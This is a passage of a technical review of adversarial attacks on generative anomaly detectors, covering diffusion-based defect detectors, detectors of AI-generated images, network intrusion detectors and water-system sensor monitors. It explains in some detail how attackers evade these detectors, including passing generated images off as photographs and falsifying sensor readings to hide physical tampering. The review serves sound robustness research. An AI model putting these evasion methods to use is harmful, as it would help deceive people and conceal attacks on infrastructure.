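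With one-step denoising, AdvRAD runs its network once, at a single noise level, instead of generating an image step by step as diffusion models usually do. At test time it is in effect a denoising autoencoder, a network that reconstructs an image from a heavily noised copy. Cao and colleagues didn't compare AdvRAD with a network trained only at that noise level, so it is unclear whether training at the other levels contributes to its robustness.

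### Stronger attacks on AdvRAD

AdvRAD draws new noise for every image, so PGD computes each gradient for one draw and the detector then uses another. Cao and colleagues tried to compensate with EOT, averaging each gradient over 20 draws. They also used AutoAttack, the combination of attacks that Azizmalayeri and colleagues had run against ATD, in a standard version and in one adapted to random defences. The table compares AUROC under each stronger attack with AUROC under ordinary PGD on the same products.

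| Attack | Products | Ordinary PGD | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOT, ℓ∞ | VisA, all 12 | 0.813 | 0.739 |
| EOT, ℓ2 | VisA, all 12 | 0.881 | 0.873 |
| AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | MVTec AD, 4 of 15 | 0.969 | 0.801 |
| AutoAttack for random defences, ℓ∞ | MVTec AD, 4 of 15 | 0.969 | 0.756 |

In the EOT test, averaging greatly reduced the AUROC for some products, from 0.633 to 0.462 on candles and from 0.724 to 0.512 on cashews, although Cao and colleagues conclude that it has little effect. AutoAttack did more damage, even though the four products it was tried on (bottles, grids, toothbrushes and wood) were among those on which AdvRAD had resisted PGD best. The headline figure of 0.811 for MVTec AD comes from ordinary PGD, so a stronger attack on all 15 categories would almost certainly lower it.

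Cao and colleagues also tried BPDA, which left AdvRAD with an AUROC of 0.883 on MVTec AD, higher than under ordinary PGD. This adds little reassurance, because BPDA's usual approximation suits classifiers but works poorly for reconstruction error. Lee and Kim found BPDA too weak even against classifiers defended by purification. A classifier with DiffPure still labelled 81.5% of images correctly under BPDA, compared with 63.6% under AutoAttack and 46.8% under PGD with direct gradients and EOT. The results for AdvRAD don't allow the same comparison between AutoAttack and PGD with EOT, because Cao and colleagues ran them on different datasets.

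AdvRAD is easier to test properly than DiffPure in one respect. It denoises in a single pass through the network, so an attacker can compute the exact gradient for any given draw of noise without the adjoint method or a shortened diffusion process.

The randomness is harder to account for. Liu and Wei argue that EOT is a transfer attack, because it optimises the perturbation for the average over many draws and the defence uses only one. They compared EOT perturbations with the best perturbation for the draw used and found a correlation of 0.17. On CIFAR-10, 71.9% of the purified images survived ordinary PGD and 59.3% survived EOT. When the attacker and the defence used the same noise, 23.7% survived.

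Cao and colleagues did not run this last test on AdvRAD, so part of its measured robustness may come from unpredictable noise rather than stable reproductions. Any protection from the noise holds if the detector draws it secretly and inspects each part once, because an attacker can't prepare for the exact draw. But if the software uses a fixed random seed, perhaps to make inspections repeatable, an attacker who knows the seed can prepare for the noise, and that protection is lost.

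### The certificate and the flaw in its theorem

Cao and colleagues also wanted a guarantee against every attack within a certain ℓ2 distance. They used randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and combines the detector's results on them. This noise is separate from the noise inside AdvRAD.

Let ν be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and let p > ½ be a lower limit on the probability that the noisy image x + ν scores above the threshold h. Theorem 5.1 in their paper claims that the average score then stays above h for every perturbation δ shorter than

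R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. A matching claim covers scores below the threshold. If σ = 0.25 and at least 90% of noisy copies trigger an alarm, then R = 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

Cao and colleagues state the theorem without a proof, and the standard argument for randomized smoothing doesn't support it. That argument has three steps:

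1. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies by ‖δ‖.
2. However the high-scoring region is shaped, the share of copies in it cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).
3. This lower limit stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

The conclusion is that more than half of the noisy copies still score above the threshold. A detector that uses a majority vote or the median score would therefore still raise the alarm. The argument doesn't limit the size of the scores, so their average could fall on either side of the threshold.

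A small example disproves the theorem even without an attack. Let the threshold be 1, and suppose 60% of noisy copies score 1.1 and 40% score 0. The probability of exceeding the threshold is 0.6, but the average score is 0.66, which is below the threshold. For a normal image, suppose 90% of copies score 0.5 and 10% score 20. Most copies pass as normal, but the average is 2.45, so the detector raises an alarm.

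Replacing the average with the median would make the guarantee valid without changing the formula for R. A valid guarantee for the average would need an upper limit on the scores and, generally, a different formula. The published results, in which Cao and colleagues made each decision by comparing the average score with the threshold, would have to be recomputed. Until then, they are better read as estimates of what a median-based detector might achieve.

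The results use a "certified AUROC", which counts a decision as correct only if the claimed radius R covers the attack. The table shows two of the four products tested.

| Product | σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.125 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Grid | 0.25 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Bottle | 0.125 | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.920 | 0.000 |
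| Bottle | 0.25 | 0.665 | 0.473 | 0.288 | 0.124 |

The zeros in the last column don't mean that an attack succeeded. With σ = 0.125, a radius of 0.2 requires p to be above 0.945, and a computer can only estimate p from a limited number of noisy copies. Even identical answers from 100 copies would establish only that p > 0.933 with 99.9% confidence. More copies might therefore turn some of the zeros into useful certificates.

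More smoothing noise gives a larger certified radius but can hide the defect, as it did with the bottles at σ = 0.25. The main ℓ∞ attack allows perturbations with a length of up to about 3.48, far beyond a radius of 0.2, so even a corrected certificate would not cover the attack behind the headline result. The certificate would also apply to the smoothed detector, not to AdvRAD in its usual form.

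### Robust detectors after AdvRAD

Most of the detectors that followed became robust without a generative model. PatchGuard, by Nafez and colleagues, trains a vision transformer to give each patch of an image an anomaly score. Because no real defects are available for training, it makes artificial ones. It locates the product, chooses a rectangle on it and distorts only that area, so the position of the artificial defect is known exactly. It then uses adversarial training at 8/255 on both the normal images and the artificial defects, which covers attacks that make normal images look defective and attacks that make defects look normal.

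On MVTec AD, PatchGuard's AUROC was 0.881 on clean images and 0.711 under a 1,000-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, four times the budget used against AdvRAD. Under AutoAttack, it was 0.708. Without adversarial training, the same network scored 0.947 on clean images and 0.129 under attack, so most of the robustness comes from that training.

Another part of the training encourages each patch to take in information from many others. Removing this part lowered the AUROC under attack from 0.711 to 0.607. That result is better evidence for it than the derivation Nafez and colleagues give, because the derivation puts an upper limit on the size of the perturbation an attacker needs, and a proof of robustness would need a lower limit.

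The comparison included GLAD, a more recent diffusion-based detector, whose AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.118. This is further evidence that using diffusion does not by itself make a detector robust.

The nearest-neighbour detector that Khan and Krawczyk attacked needs only a few normal images. It represents each patch using DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model. When the detector stored four images per product, their attack at 8/255 lowered its AUROC on MVTec AD from 0.975 to 0.258.

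Their defence leaves DINOv2 unchanged. It shifts the image by up to seven pixels in eight ways, which disturbs the alignment between the perturbation and the model's grid of patches, and takes the median of the resulting scores. A small network also corrects the features before the comparison. It learns from attacked and noisy versions of the stored images to restore the clean features and leave already clean ones unchanged. Unlike DiffPure, this purification didn't noticeably erase defects, since the clean AUROC remained at 0.977.

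The defence raised the AUROC under attack to 0.762. An adaptive attack that took the shifts and the correction into account lowered it to 0.671. Both figures may be too high, because the attack's objective was unsuitable for whole images. On a defective product, it lowered the scores of the defective patches but raised those of the normal ones. The image's score is the average of its highest 1% of patch distances, so raising the normal patches' scores works against hiding the defect.

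Khan and Krawczyk also reran two earlier detectors, PatchGuard and COBRA. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025) had trained COBRA on attacked normal images and artificial anomalies in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*. The next table shows the results on MVTec AD.

| Detector | Tested by | Budget | Clean | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRAD | Cao and colleagues | 2/255 | 0.939 | 0.811 |
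| COBRA | Khan and Krawczyk | 2/255 | 0.891 | 0.751 |
| PatchGuard | Nafez and colleagues | 8/255 | 0.881 | 0.711 |
| PatchGuard | Khan and Krawczyk | 8/255 | 0.927 | 0.683 |
| DINOv2 with defence, adaptive attack | Khan and Krawczyk | 8/255 | 0.977 | 0.671 |

The two PatchGuard results show how much the implementation can matter. Khan and Krawczyk used a weaker attack, with 20 PGD steps instead of the original 1,000, yet measured a lower AUROC under attack and a higher one on clean images.

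AdvRAD's lead over COBRA is about as large as such differences, and it can't be compared directly with the others because they were tested at larger budgets. Khan and Krawczyk describe AdvRAD but didn't rerun it, and Nafez and colleagues left it out of their comparison. The evidence for its robustness therefore still comes from its designers' own tests at 2/255, and its robustness at 8/255 is unknown.

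## Diffusion-based detectors of generated images and attacks that transfer between them

Cao and colleagues made separate perturbations for each defect detector and didn't try them on the others. *Fragile Reconstruction*, an April 2026 study by Haoyang Jiang, Mingyang Yi and colleagues, ran such transfer tests on detectors that distinguish AI-generated images from real photographs.

Diffusion-based detectors of generated images rely on the observation that a generative model reproduces its own images more accurately than photographs. Like many anomaly detectors, they pass an image through the model and measure the reconstruction error, but here a low error suggests that the image is generated. If the model's own images count as the normal class, photographs are the anomalies. To pass off a generated image as a photograph, an attacker must therefore raise its error, which corresponds to causing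 a false alarm in an anomaly detector. In the one-sided tests on digits, false alarms were also easier to cause than missed anomalies.

Two of the three detectors in the study also use classifiers trained on both real and generated images, whereas an anomaly detector usually learns from normal data alone.

### Three measures of reconstruction

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, use a deterministic form of diffusion that adds no random noise. Twenty steps, called the inversion I, turn the image x into a point in the space of noise, and another twenty, R, turn that point back into an image. The result is a picture of the differences,

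DIRE(x) = |x − R(I(x))|,

which a trained classifier labels as real or generated.

Wang and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 99.9% on images from eight diffusion models, but Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024) found in *AEROBLADE* that the published difference pictures behind this result were compressed JPEG files for photographs and uncompressed PNG files for generated images. When they converted the PNG files to JPEG, accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 50%, because the classifiers labelled everything as real. Jiang and colleagues trained new DIRE classifiers, but their photographs came from ImageNet, a collection of JPEG files, so traces of compression may still have helped the classifiers.

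LaRE² (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2024) detects generated images using the latent space of Stable Diffusion. An encoder turns the image into a code, the detector adds random noise η to the code, and the diffusion model makes a single prediction η̂ of that noise. The detector averages (η − η̂)² over four draws of noise to produce an error map. AdvRAD, the diffusion-based defect detector, also depends on the error η − η̂, but in pixel space.

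The LaRE² classifier receives the image as well as the reconstruction-error map, so it does not test reconstruction error alone. When Luo and colleagues trained it on one generator and tested it on eight, accuracy was 73.1% with the image alone, 66.2% with the map alone and 84.5% with both.

AEROBLADE, designed by Ricker and colleagues, detects generated images with a generator's autoencoder alone, without running diffusion. Generators such as Stable Diffusion work on compressed codes and use an autoencoder, often a VAE, to convert between codes and images. AEROBLADE passes the image through this autoencoder and compares input and output with LPIPS, a distance based on the features of a pretrained image classifier. It can try several autoencoders and keep the smallest distance. Without any training, it detected between 96.3% and 99.9% of the images from seven generators at a false alarm rate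 of 5%.

| Detector | Reconstruction | Random noise | Basis of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIRE | Diffusion, 20 steps each way | None | Classifier that sees the difference picture |
| LaRE² | One noise prediction in latent space | Four draws, averaged | Classifier that sees the error map and the image |
| AEROBLADE | Autoencoder only | None | Threshold on one distance |

### Gradients through a long diffusion process

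A white-box attacker can compute the gradient for LaRE² or AEROBLADE with ordinary backpropagation, because these detectors make only a few passes through their networks. DIRE runs its diffusion model about 40 times, and backpropagation would have to keep the intermediate results of every run in memory.

Jiang and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which treats the diffusion process as a differential equation, dx/dt = v(x, t), where the diffusion model determines v. Let a(t) be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the image at time t. It follows an equation of its own:

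da/dt = −(∂v/∂x)ᵀ a.

The method works as follows:

1. Run the process forwards and keep only the final image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to that image, which is the final value of a.
3. Solve both equations backwards in time, recalculating x along the way and using it to update a.
4. Read off a at the starting time, which is the gradient for the input.

DIRE also compares the reconstruction with x directly, which adds one simple term to the gradient. Memory use no longer depends on the number of steps.

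Suppose x is a single number and v = 0.5x for two units of time, so the process multiplies x by e¹ ≈ 2.72. If the loss is the final x, a is 1 at the final time and grows to 2.72 when solved backward to the start, which is the correct gradient. But a detector that takes four coarse steps multiplies x by 1.25 at each step, or by about 2.44 in total. The exact adjoint solution is therefore about 11% too large for the calculation the detector performs. In a network with thousands of inputs, such errors can also change the direction of the gradient.

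*Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) likewise describes the method as exact in theory, but with an accuracy that depends on the numerical solver in practice. *ADBM* (2024) describes an alternative, gradient checkpointing, which computes the full gradient with less memory but takes more time. Inaccurate gradients made DiffPure look more robust than it was, but they can't explain successful attacks.

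### Almost complete reversal under white-box attack

Jiang and colleagues combined the three detection methods with four generators to obtain 12 detectors. The generators were ADM, which works on pixels; Stable Diffusion 1.5; VQDM, which uses a discrete latent space; and FLUX, which uses flow matching. For each generator, the training set had 40,000 photographs and 40,000 generated images, and the test set had 5,000 of each. They used a version of PGD that adapts its step size, with 100 steps and a maximum perturbation of 8/255, to try to make the detectors classify photographs as generated and generated images as real.

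Accuracy fell to nearly 0% for all 12 detectors. With equal numbers of real and generated images, guessing would give 50%, so the attack had reversed almost every decision. AEROBLADE still labelled about 20% of images correctly at a perturbation budget of 1/255. LaRE² withstood small budgets on ADM and FLUX until the attack had run for more steps. DIRE failed almost immediately.

### What the transferred perturbations do

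In the transfer tests, the substitute detector and the target differed in the generator they were trained on, the detection method, or both. Jiang and colleagues report that perturbations fooled detectors trained on another generator in almost all cases, which they attribute to the detectors' ability to generalise to unfamiliar generators. That explanation fits LaRE² better than DIRE, whose accuracy dropped considerably on some unfamiliar generators, such as FLUX, even without an attack.

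Perturbations also transferred between detection methods trained on the same data. The next table covers the hardest case, in which the method differs and the generator may too. Each entry gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation over 16 combinations of generators.

| Perturbations made for | Detector attacked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DIRE | LaRE² | 50.39% ± 0.71 |
| DIRE | AEROBLADE | 50.00% ± 0.00 |
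| LaRE² | DIRE | 52.04% ± 4.30 |
| LaRE² | AEROBLADE | 50.00% ± 0.00 |
| AEROBLADE | DIRE | 49.27% ± 1.16 |
| AEROBLADE | LaRE² | 49.93% ± 0.18 |

Jiang and colleagues call this setting fully black-box, but in four of the 16 combinations both detectors had trained on the same generator.

AEROBLADE's accuracy was 50.00% in every test, which is too regular to come from guessing. Random labels for 10,000 images would make accuracy vary by about half a percentage point between tests. The obvious explanation is that AEROBLADE gave every image the same label, which was correct for half of them. Jiang and colleagues reach the same conclusion and call the effect "deterministic collapse".

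Their appendix supports this only indirectly. They gave the detectors images of pure random noise. AEROBLADE labeled all of them real, and the DIRE detector trained on ADM labeled all of them generated. This shows that these detectors have a default label for unfamiliar input, but the test didn't use attacked images. Counting the labels separately for attacked photographs and attacked generated images would settle the question.

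To reduce accuracy to 0%, as the white-box attack did, an attack must push photographs and generated images in opposite directions. If the detector gave every image the same label under the transferred attack, those perturbations seem to have pushed both kinds of image in the same direction. By contrast, the perturbations that Lo and colleagues made on GPND lowered a plain autoencoder's AUROC on CIFAR-10 well below 0.5, so their direction partly transferred.

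The scores may also have remained useful despite an accuracy of 50%. Suppose AEROBLADE classifies an image as generated if its distance is below 0.05. A generated image has a distance of 0.02 and a photograph 0.08. If perturbations add 0.10 to both, the distances become 0.12 and 0.18, and the detector classifies both images as real. Accuracy is 50%, but the AUROC is still 1, and a new threshold of 0.15 would separate them.

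For someone spreading generated images, the label a detector assigns matters more than its accuracy. A detector that labels every image real misses all the attacked generated images, while one that labels every image generated still catches them but also rejects attacked photographs.

In the random-noise control, DIRE kept about 85% accuracy on FLUX and LaRE² about 75%, while transferred attacks brought accuracy close to 50% in nearly all combinations. The control is probably too weak, because PGD tends to push many pixels to the edge of the perturbation budget, whereas most values of bounded Gaussian noise may be much smaller. Random changes of exactly ±8/255 would be a stricter comparison.

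### A one-sided test of the autoencoder detectors

*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, an August 2026 study by Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, avoids the problem with the threshold by measuring AUROC. The study attacked only generated images, 300 in all, and compared them with 100 unaltered photographs. It tested AEROBLADE, which Ricker and Fischer helped design, and two later detectors, HFI and RDD, both of which correct the reconstruction error for simple image content such as plain backgrounds.

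One attack moves the image's latent code as far as possible from the original code. The other directly increases the LPIPS distance between the attacked image and its reconstruction, and was clearly more effective. The AUROC generally fell to 0.5 or below at a budget of 3/255 or 4/255. Because the photographs were unchanged, no new threshold could restore the original performance.

The perturbations also remained effective when the detector used a different autoencoder from the one under attack. An attacker may not need this transfer, because anyone who generates an image with an openly available model also has its autoencoder, and a detector works best with that same autoencoder.

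One result suggests that reconstruction measures don't all share the same weakness. RDD can add a second score, based on how well a diffusion model denoises the image's latent code. On 100 images from the generator Midjourney, this score was close to guessing before the attack and became more accurate as the perturbations grew. Adding it to RDD reduced the damage from the latent attack considerably, but helped much less against the LPIPS attack. The attacks didn't target this second score, so an adaptive attacker might defeat both scores.

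### Two defences that mostly failed

Jiang and colleagues tried purification with the same generator that had produced the fake images. They added noise equal to 1–10% of the full diffusion schedule and then removed it. In most settings, accuracy stayed near 50%. The perturbations had been made without accounting for the purifier, so an adaptive attack might have been more effective.

They suggest that the perturbations survive purification because it resembles the reconstruction that the attack already accounted for. Purification also lowered accuracy on images that had not been attacked, to 62.8% for DIRE, 53.8% for AEROBLADE and 51.1% for LaRE². Purifying a photograph makes it partly the output of a generative model, which removes most of the difference that the detector needs. DiffPure similarly erased manufacturing defects.

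The other defence was adversarial training, which applies only to the two detectors with trained classifiers. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under the 100-step attack at 8/255.

| Generator | DIRE, clean | DIRE, attacked | LaRE², clean | LaRE², attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 64.4% | 0.0% | 74.0% | 23.1% |
| FLUX | 85.6% | 0.0% | 98.1% | 90.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.4% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 27.9% |
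| VQDM | 76.4% | 3.4% | 75.5% | 38.5% |

LaRE² became robust on FLUX, but on the other three generators the attack still reversed most decisions.

### Are the residuals too weak?

Jiang and colleagues explain the difference between DIRE and LaRE² by the strength of the reconstruction residual, which is what remains after comparing an image with its reconstruction. If φ(x) is the residual or other feature that the detector extracts, they measure

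ρ = ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖.

A value of 1 means the attack changed the feature by as much as the feature's original size. DIRE averaged about 0.9 on every generator, and LaRE² had lower values. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the perturbation masks DIRE's residuals, so adversarial training has no usable signal.

Other evidence makes a weak signal plausible. Ricker and colleagues found that autoencoders reproduce plain areas well in both photographs and generated images, and that the two differ mainly in areas with fine detail. Small perturbations alter the same kind of detail.

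The training experiment is a poor test of this explanation, however, because the two detectors were trained differently. To save computing time, Jiang and colleagues perturbed DIRE's difference pictures directly instead of the images. They converted the image budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, into a limit of 0.0089 on each value of the difference picture. If both use the same scale, this limit is less than a third of the change that a real attack could cause even if the reconstruction stayed fixed, so DIRE may have failed because it trained on attacks that were too weak.

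For LaRE², the training attack perturbed the image and recalculated the error map, but left the map out of the gradient computation. The attack therefore concentrated on the part of the classifier that processes the image directly. DIRE has no such part, so the robustness of LaRE² on FLUX could come from ordinary image features that have little to do with reconstruction.

The measure ρ has several problems. Jiang and colleagues decoded the LaRE² features into pixels before computing it, whereas the classifier uses the undecoded map. A large ρ also doesn't necessarily mean that the signal is hidden. If a generated image has an error of 1 and a photograph has an error of 10, raising the first error to 2 gives ρ = 1 but leaves a wide gap. The change should be compared with the difference between the classes rather than the size of the feature. Without adversarial training, LaRE² fell to nearly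 0% despite its lower ρ, so strong residuals alone don't protect a detector.

### Why AdvRAD may have held up better

The attacks on AdvRAD used a budget of only 2/255, a quarter of the main budget used by Jiang and colleagues. The smaller budget must explain part of the contrast, but not all of it, because AEROBLADE already misclassified about 80% of images at 1/255.

The detectors also differ in their use of random noise. DIRE and AEROBLADE add none, so an attacker can predict their output exactly, while AdvRAD adds fresh noise to each image. LaRE² also adds noise and still failed, but it averages four draws, which makes the result more predictable. Its classifier also receives the image without noise, so an attacker can bypass the noisy part.

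The size of the residual probably matters most. In the earlier example of stained leather, AdvRAD's residual was dozens of times larger than the change the attacker could make to a pixel. A generated image and a photograph may differ only in how accurately a model reproduces their texture, so a much smaller change can reverse which one has the larger residual. This version of the weak-residual explanation depends on the gap between the classes. If it is right, AdvRAD should also be easier to fool on faint defects.

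Attacking AdvRAD at 8/255 would show how much of its robustness comes from the smaller perturbation budget. A version of LaRE² that takes only the error map as input would better test the effect of noise, since an attacker could no longer bypass the noise by exploiting the image input.

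## Network traffic and sensor detectors attacked under real-world limits

In the attacks on images, the attacker could change any pixel and usually used the detector's gradients to choose the changes. Intruders on a computer network or in a water plant can alter only some of the data, must produce data that could really occur, and may get no feedback except whether an alarm goes off. However, their changes don't have to be invisible to a person, as long as the intrusion still works.

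### What an intruder can change

Network detectors usually score features computed from each connection, such as its duration and the number of packets and bytes it carries. These features depend on one another. If a connection carries 5,000 bytes in 10 packets, the average packet size is 500 bytes. PGD would change the three numbers separately, perhaps to 5,020 bytes, 11 packets and an average of 490 bytes, a combination that no real connection could have. Other features, such as the protocol, are fixed, and changing some features can make the intrusion fail. For example, a flood of requests that slows down enough to look normal may no longer overwhelm the server.

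*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) distinguishes attacks that change only the list of features from end-to-end attacks, which produce the traffic itself. Eight of the nine attacks on intrusion detectors in its summary table change only features. An attacker who finds a harmless-looking list of features still has to find traffic that matches it, and such traffic may not exist.

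Limited feedback also makes attacks harder. Suppose an attacker has one connection that passes the detector and one that raises an alarm, and can create any mixture of the two. By repeatedly testing the midpoint between the closest passing and failing mixtures, the attacker can locate the threshold in ten queries to within about a thousandth of the distance between the original connections. But this finds the threshold along only one line in a space of dozens of features, and every query that raises an alarm may alert the operator.

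### A query-limited attack on seven detectors

In 2019, Kuppa and colleagues published an attack that needs only the detector's decisions and tries to use few queries. They tested it on seven detectors trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a collection of simulated network traffic. Four are generative: a plain autoencoder, AnoGAN, ALAD and DAGMM. DAGMM, the deep autoencoding Gaussian mixture model, combines an autoencoder's code with its reconstruction error and measures how unlikely the combination is under a mixture of Gaussians. Of the three non-generative detectors, a one-class support vector machine and deep SVDD learn a boundary around normal data, and an isolation forest measures how few random splits separate a point from the rest.

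The attack relies on real traffic filling only a small part of the space of possible feature lists. This part resembles a curved surface with fewer dimensions, called a manifold. The attacker collects samples of traffic and the detector's responses to them, then approximates the manifold with spherical patches. This approximation reduces the number of queries and helps the attacker estimate the detector's thresholds. The attacker then searches the patches for a version of the intrusion that raises no alarm, while limiting the size of the change and the shift in the distribution of the data.

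Curved patches are useful because a search along them can stay among realistic values, while a straight line between two real data points may not. For example, if all real data lie on a circle with a radius of 1, the midpoint of the straight line between two points a quarter-turn apart is only 0.71 from the centre, far from any real data.

CA, Inc.'s patent *Identifying and protecting against an attack against an anomaly detector* describes a defence that uses a similar division. The method fits a sphere to each group of neighbouring training points, trains a small detector for each sphere, and treats an input as an attack if enough of the detectors flag it.

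Two reviews report different success rates for the attack by Kuppa and colleagues. Alatwi and Morisset (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, put the rate above 70% on all seven detectors. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* rates the attack as effective, which it defines as a success rate above 90%. Both could be right if 70% was only the lower limit, but neither review gives results for each detector, so they don't show whether AnoGAN or ALAD was easier to fool than the isolation forest. Like the attacks on industrial defect detectors, this one worked on detectors with and without a generative model.

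The attack does close one gap in the evidence on AnoGAN. An attacker who uses only the detector's decisions doesn't need the gradient of the 500-step latent search, which white-box attackers have to deal with.

Kuppa and colleagues came closer to realistic traffic than most. They produced a complete packet capture file and changed only properties that should not affect the intrusion, such as when packets are sent. However, they didn't run the altered traffic to check that the intrusion still worked. The attack is also only loosely "black-box", because the attacker has to know which features the detector uses.

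### What feature limits do to attack success

Restricting the features that an attacker can change limits the damage, but how much depends on which features can still be changed. Alatwi and Morisset describe a study by Martins and colleagues of six intrusion detectors on two datasets. The attacks lowered the average area under the ROC curve (AUC) by 40% on CICIDS2017 and by 13% on NSL-KDD. Alatwi and Morisset attribute the difference to the larger share of modifiable features in CICIDS2017. The AUC of the one autoencoder in the study fell by only 1% on each dataset. The autoencoder may have been robust, or the attacks, which came from research on classifiers, may have been poorly suited to it.

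Other results make robustness the less likely explanation. Clements and colleagues attacked Kitsune, which uses many autoencoders to detect intrusions in small networks. With full knowledge of the detector, they hid every intrusion they tried, in some tests by changing an average of only 1.38 features. They changed the features directly, so real traffic might not be able to produce the altered values. Sharon and colleagues avoided this problem by altering only the timing of packets. Their attack succeeded 99.99% of the time against detectors that included Kitsune's autoencoders, a plain autoencoder and an isolation forest. Changing timing alone can therefore be enough to evade detection, at least if the attacker can change it substantially.

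Yang and colleagues tested an ordinary autoencoder and a VAE with a white-box attack that could change only modifiable features. The attack hid more intrusions from the ordinary autoencoder than from the VAE. This agrees with the small advantage VAEs had in Lo and colleagues' image tests.

Abusnaina and colleagues found that adversarial training protected a traffic classifier against standard attacks but not against their own, which merged a malicious connection's features with those of a harmless one to keep the result plausible. Training a detector on examples that could not occur in real traffic may therefore do little to protect it from realistic attacks.

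A simpler defence is to remove the features that an attacker can easily change. Apruzzese and colleagues tested this on three ordinary classifiers. Their attack on three features lowered recall, the share of intrusions detected, from at least 0.93 to between 0.31 and 0.34. Classifiers trained without those features had a recall of 0.76 to 0.89, which is better than the original classifiers under attack but worse than before it.

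### Hiding an attack on a water system

Erba and colleagues studied an attacker who is already manipulating a physical process and falsifies sensor readings to hide the attack. In a water distribution system, local controllers report pressures, flows and tank levels to a central computer, where an autoencoder checks them. The detector averages the squared reconstruction error over all sensors and a short period, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

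The attacker here is limited in how many sensors it can alter, with no separate limit on how far it can change each reading. In a test with images, this would be like painting over a defect. The threat is realistic for a water system because a tank can still overflow while its sensors report false readings.

The white-box attack doesn't use a gradient. At each time step it works as follows:

1. It finds the sensor with the largest reconstruction error.
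2. It tries other values from that sensor's normal range and keeps the one that lowers the total error most.
3. It repeats this with the new readings until the error is below the threshold or the attack reaches a limit on the number of attempts. If changing one sensor doesn't help, it tries the next.

The black-box attacker records normal readings, trains a separate autoencoder on them and passes the anomalous readings through it, which makes them look more normal. The attacker never queries the detector, and rounds the autoencoder's output where necessary, since a pump can only be on or off. As a baseline, Erba and colleagues used a replay attack, which sends readings recorded on an earlier day.

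They tested all three on BATADAL, a simulated system with 43 sensors, and on WADI, a working 82-sensor testbed in Singapore. The table gives the detector's recall on WADI, which was 0.68 without concealment.

| Sensors controlled | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
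| Those of one controller | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The white-box attack lowered recall to 0.12 with only four sensors. Erba and colleagues favoured the attacker by choosing the sensors that the unrestricted attack had changed most often. But the attack also lowered recall to 0.12 when limited to the sensors of a single controller, a more natural limit, so the result doesn't depend on that choice.

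The replay attack shows how dependencies between features can help a defender. When the attack replayed readings from 30 sensors, recall rose above the original 0.68 because those readings no longer matched the other 52. For example, a pump might appear to be off while the flow behind it stayed high.

Both attacks were also fast enough to use on WADI, which takes a reading every second. The white-box attack took 0.60 seconds per time step on average, and the black-box attack took 0.005. In a live trial on the testbed, the detector detected four of five physical manipulations when they were not concealed and none when either attack was used to conceal them. The attacker could change every sensor reading in this trial.

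### Why the concealed readings fooled other detectors

Erba and colleagues also sent the black-box attacker's readings to two other detectors, both trained on BATADAL. One used an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step, and the other used a convolutional network. When the attacker controlled all 43 sensors, recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 for the LSTM and from 0.67 to 0.18 for the convolutional network, compared with a fall from 0.60 to 0.14 for the autoencoder. When the attacker controlled four sensors, recall was 0.38 for the LSTM and 0.50 for the convolutional network.

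This strong transfer between different architectures is weaker evidence of a shared flaw than it appears. The attacker's autoencoder replaced anomalous readings with ones that resemble normal operation, which any good model of normal operation should accept, rather than searching for a small perturbation that happens to confuse networks. A replay of all 43 sensors lowered recall to 0 for all three detectors for the same reason. No detector can find an anomaly that the attacker has removed from the data, so the remedy is to secure some of the sensors or check them independently.

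The white-box attack is better evidence of a weakness in the autoencoder than the black-box attack, because it stops as soon as the error falls below the threshold and its readings kept the error closer to the threshold. Erba and colleagues didn't test whether the white-box readings fooled the other detectors.

### Reconstruction and forecasting in time series

Tariq, Le and Woo (2022), in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, returned to ordinary gradient attacks and applied them to three detectors for sensor data:

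- MSCRED reconstructs its input with an encoder and decoder, so it is a generative detector in the sense used here.
- MTAD-GAT is partly generative. It combines reconstruction with a forecast of the next readings, using a network that represents the relations between sensors as a graph.
- CLMPPCA is a forecasting detector. It predicts future readings and uses the prediction error as its score, so it doesn't reproduce its input.

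The attacker could change every reading by up to 0.1 standard deviations. The next table gives the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct). The last column shows attacks made on a simpler substitute of the same general type as the target.

| Detector | Data | Clean | PGD | PGD through a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCRED | Synthetic | 0.890 | 0.492 | 0.655 |
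| MTAD-GAT | Mars rover | 0.950 | 0.687 | 0.727 |
| MTAD-GAT | Soil moisture satellite | 0.894 | 0.775 | 0.815 |
| MTAD-GAT | Computer servers | 0.999 | 0.665 | 0.749 |

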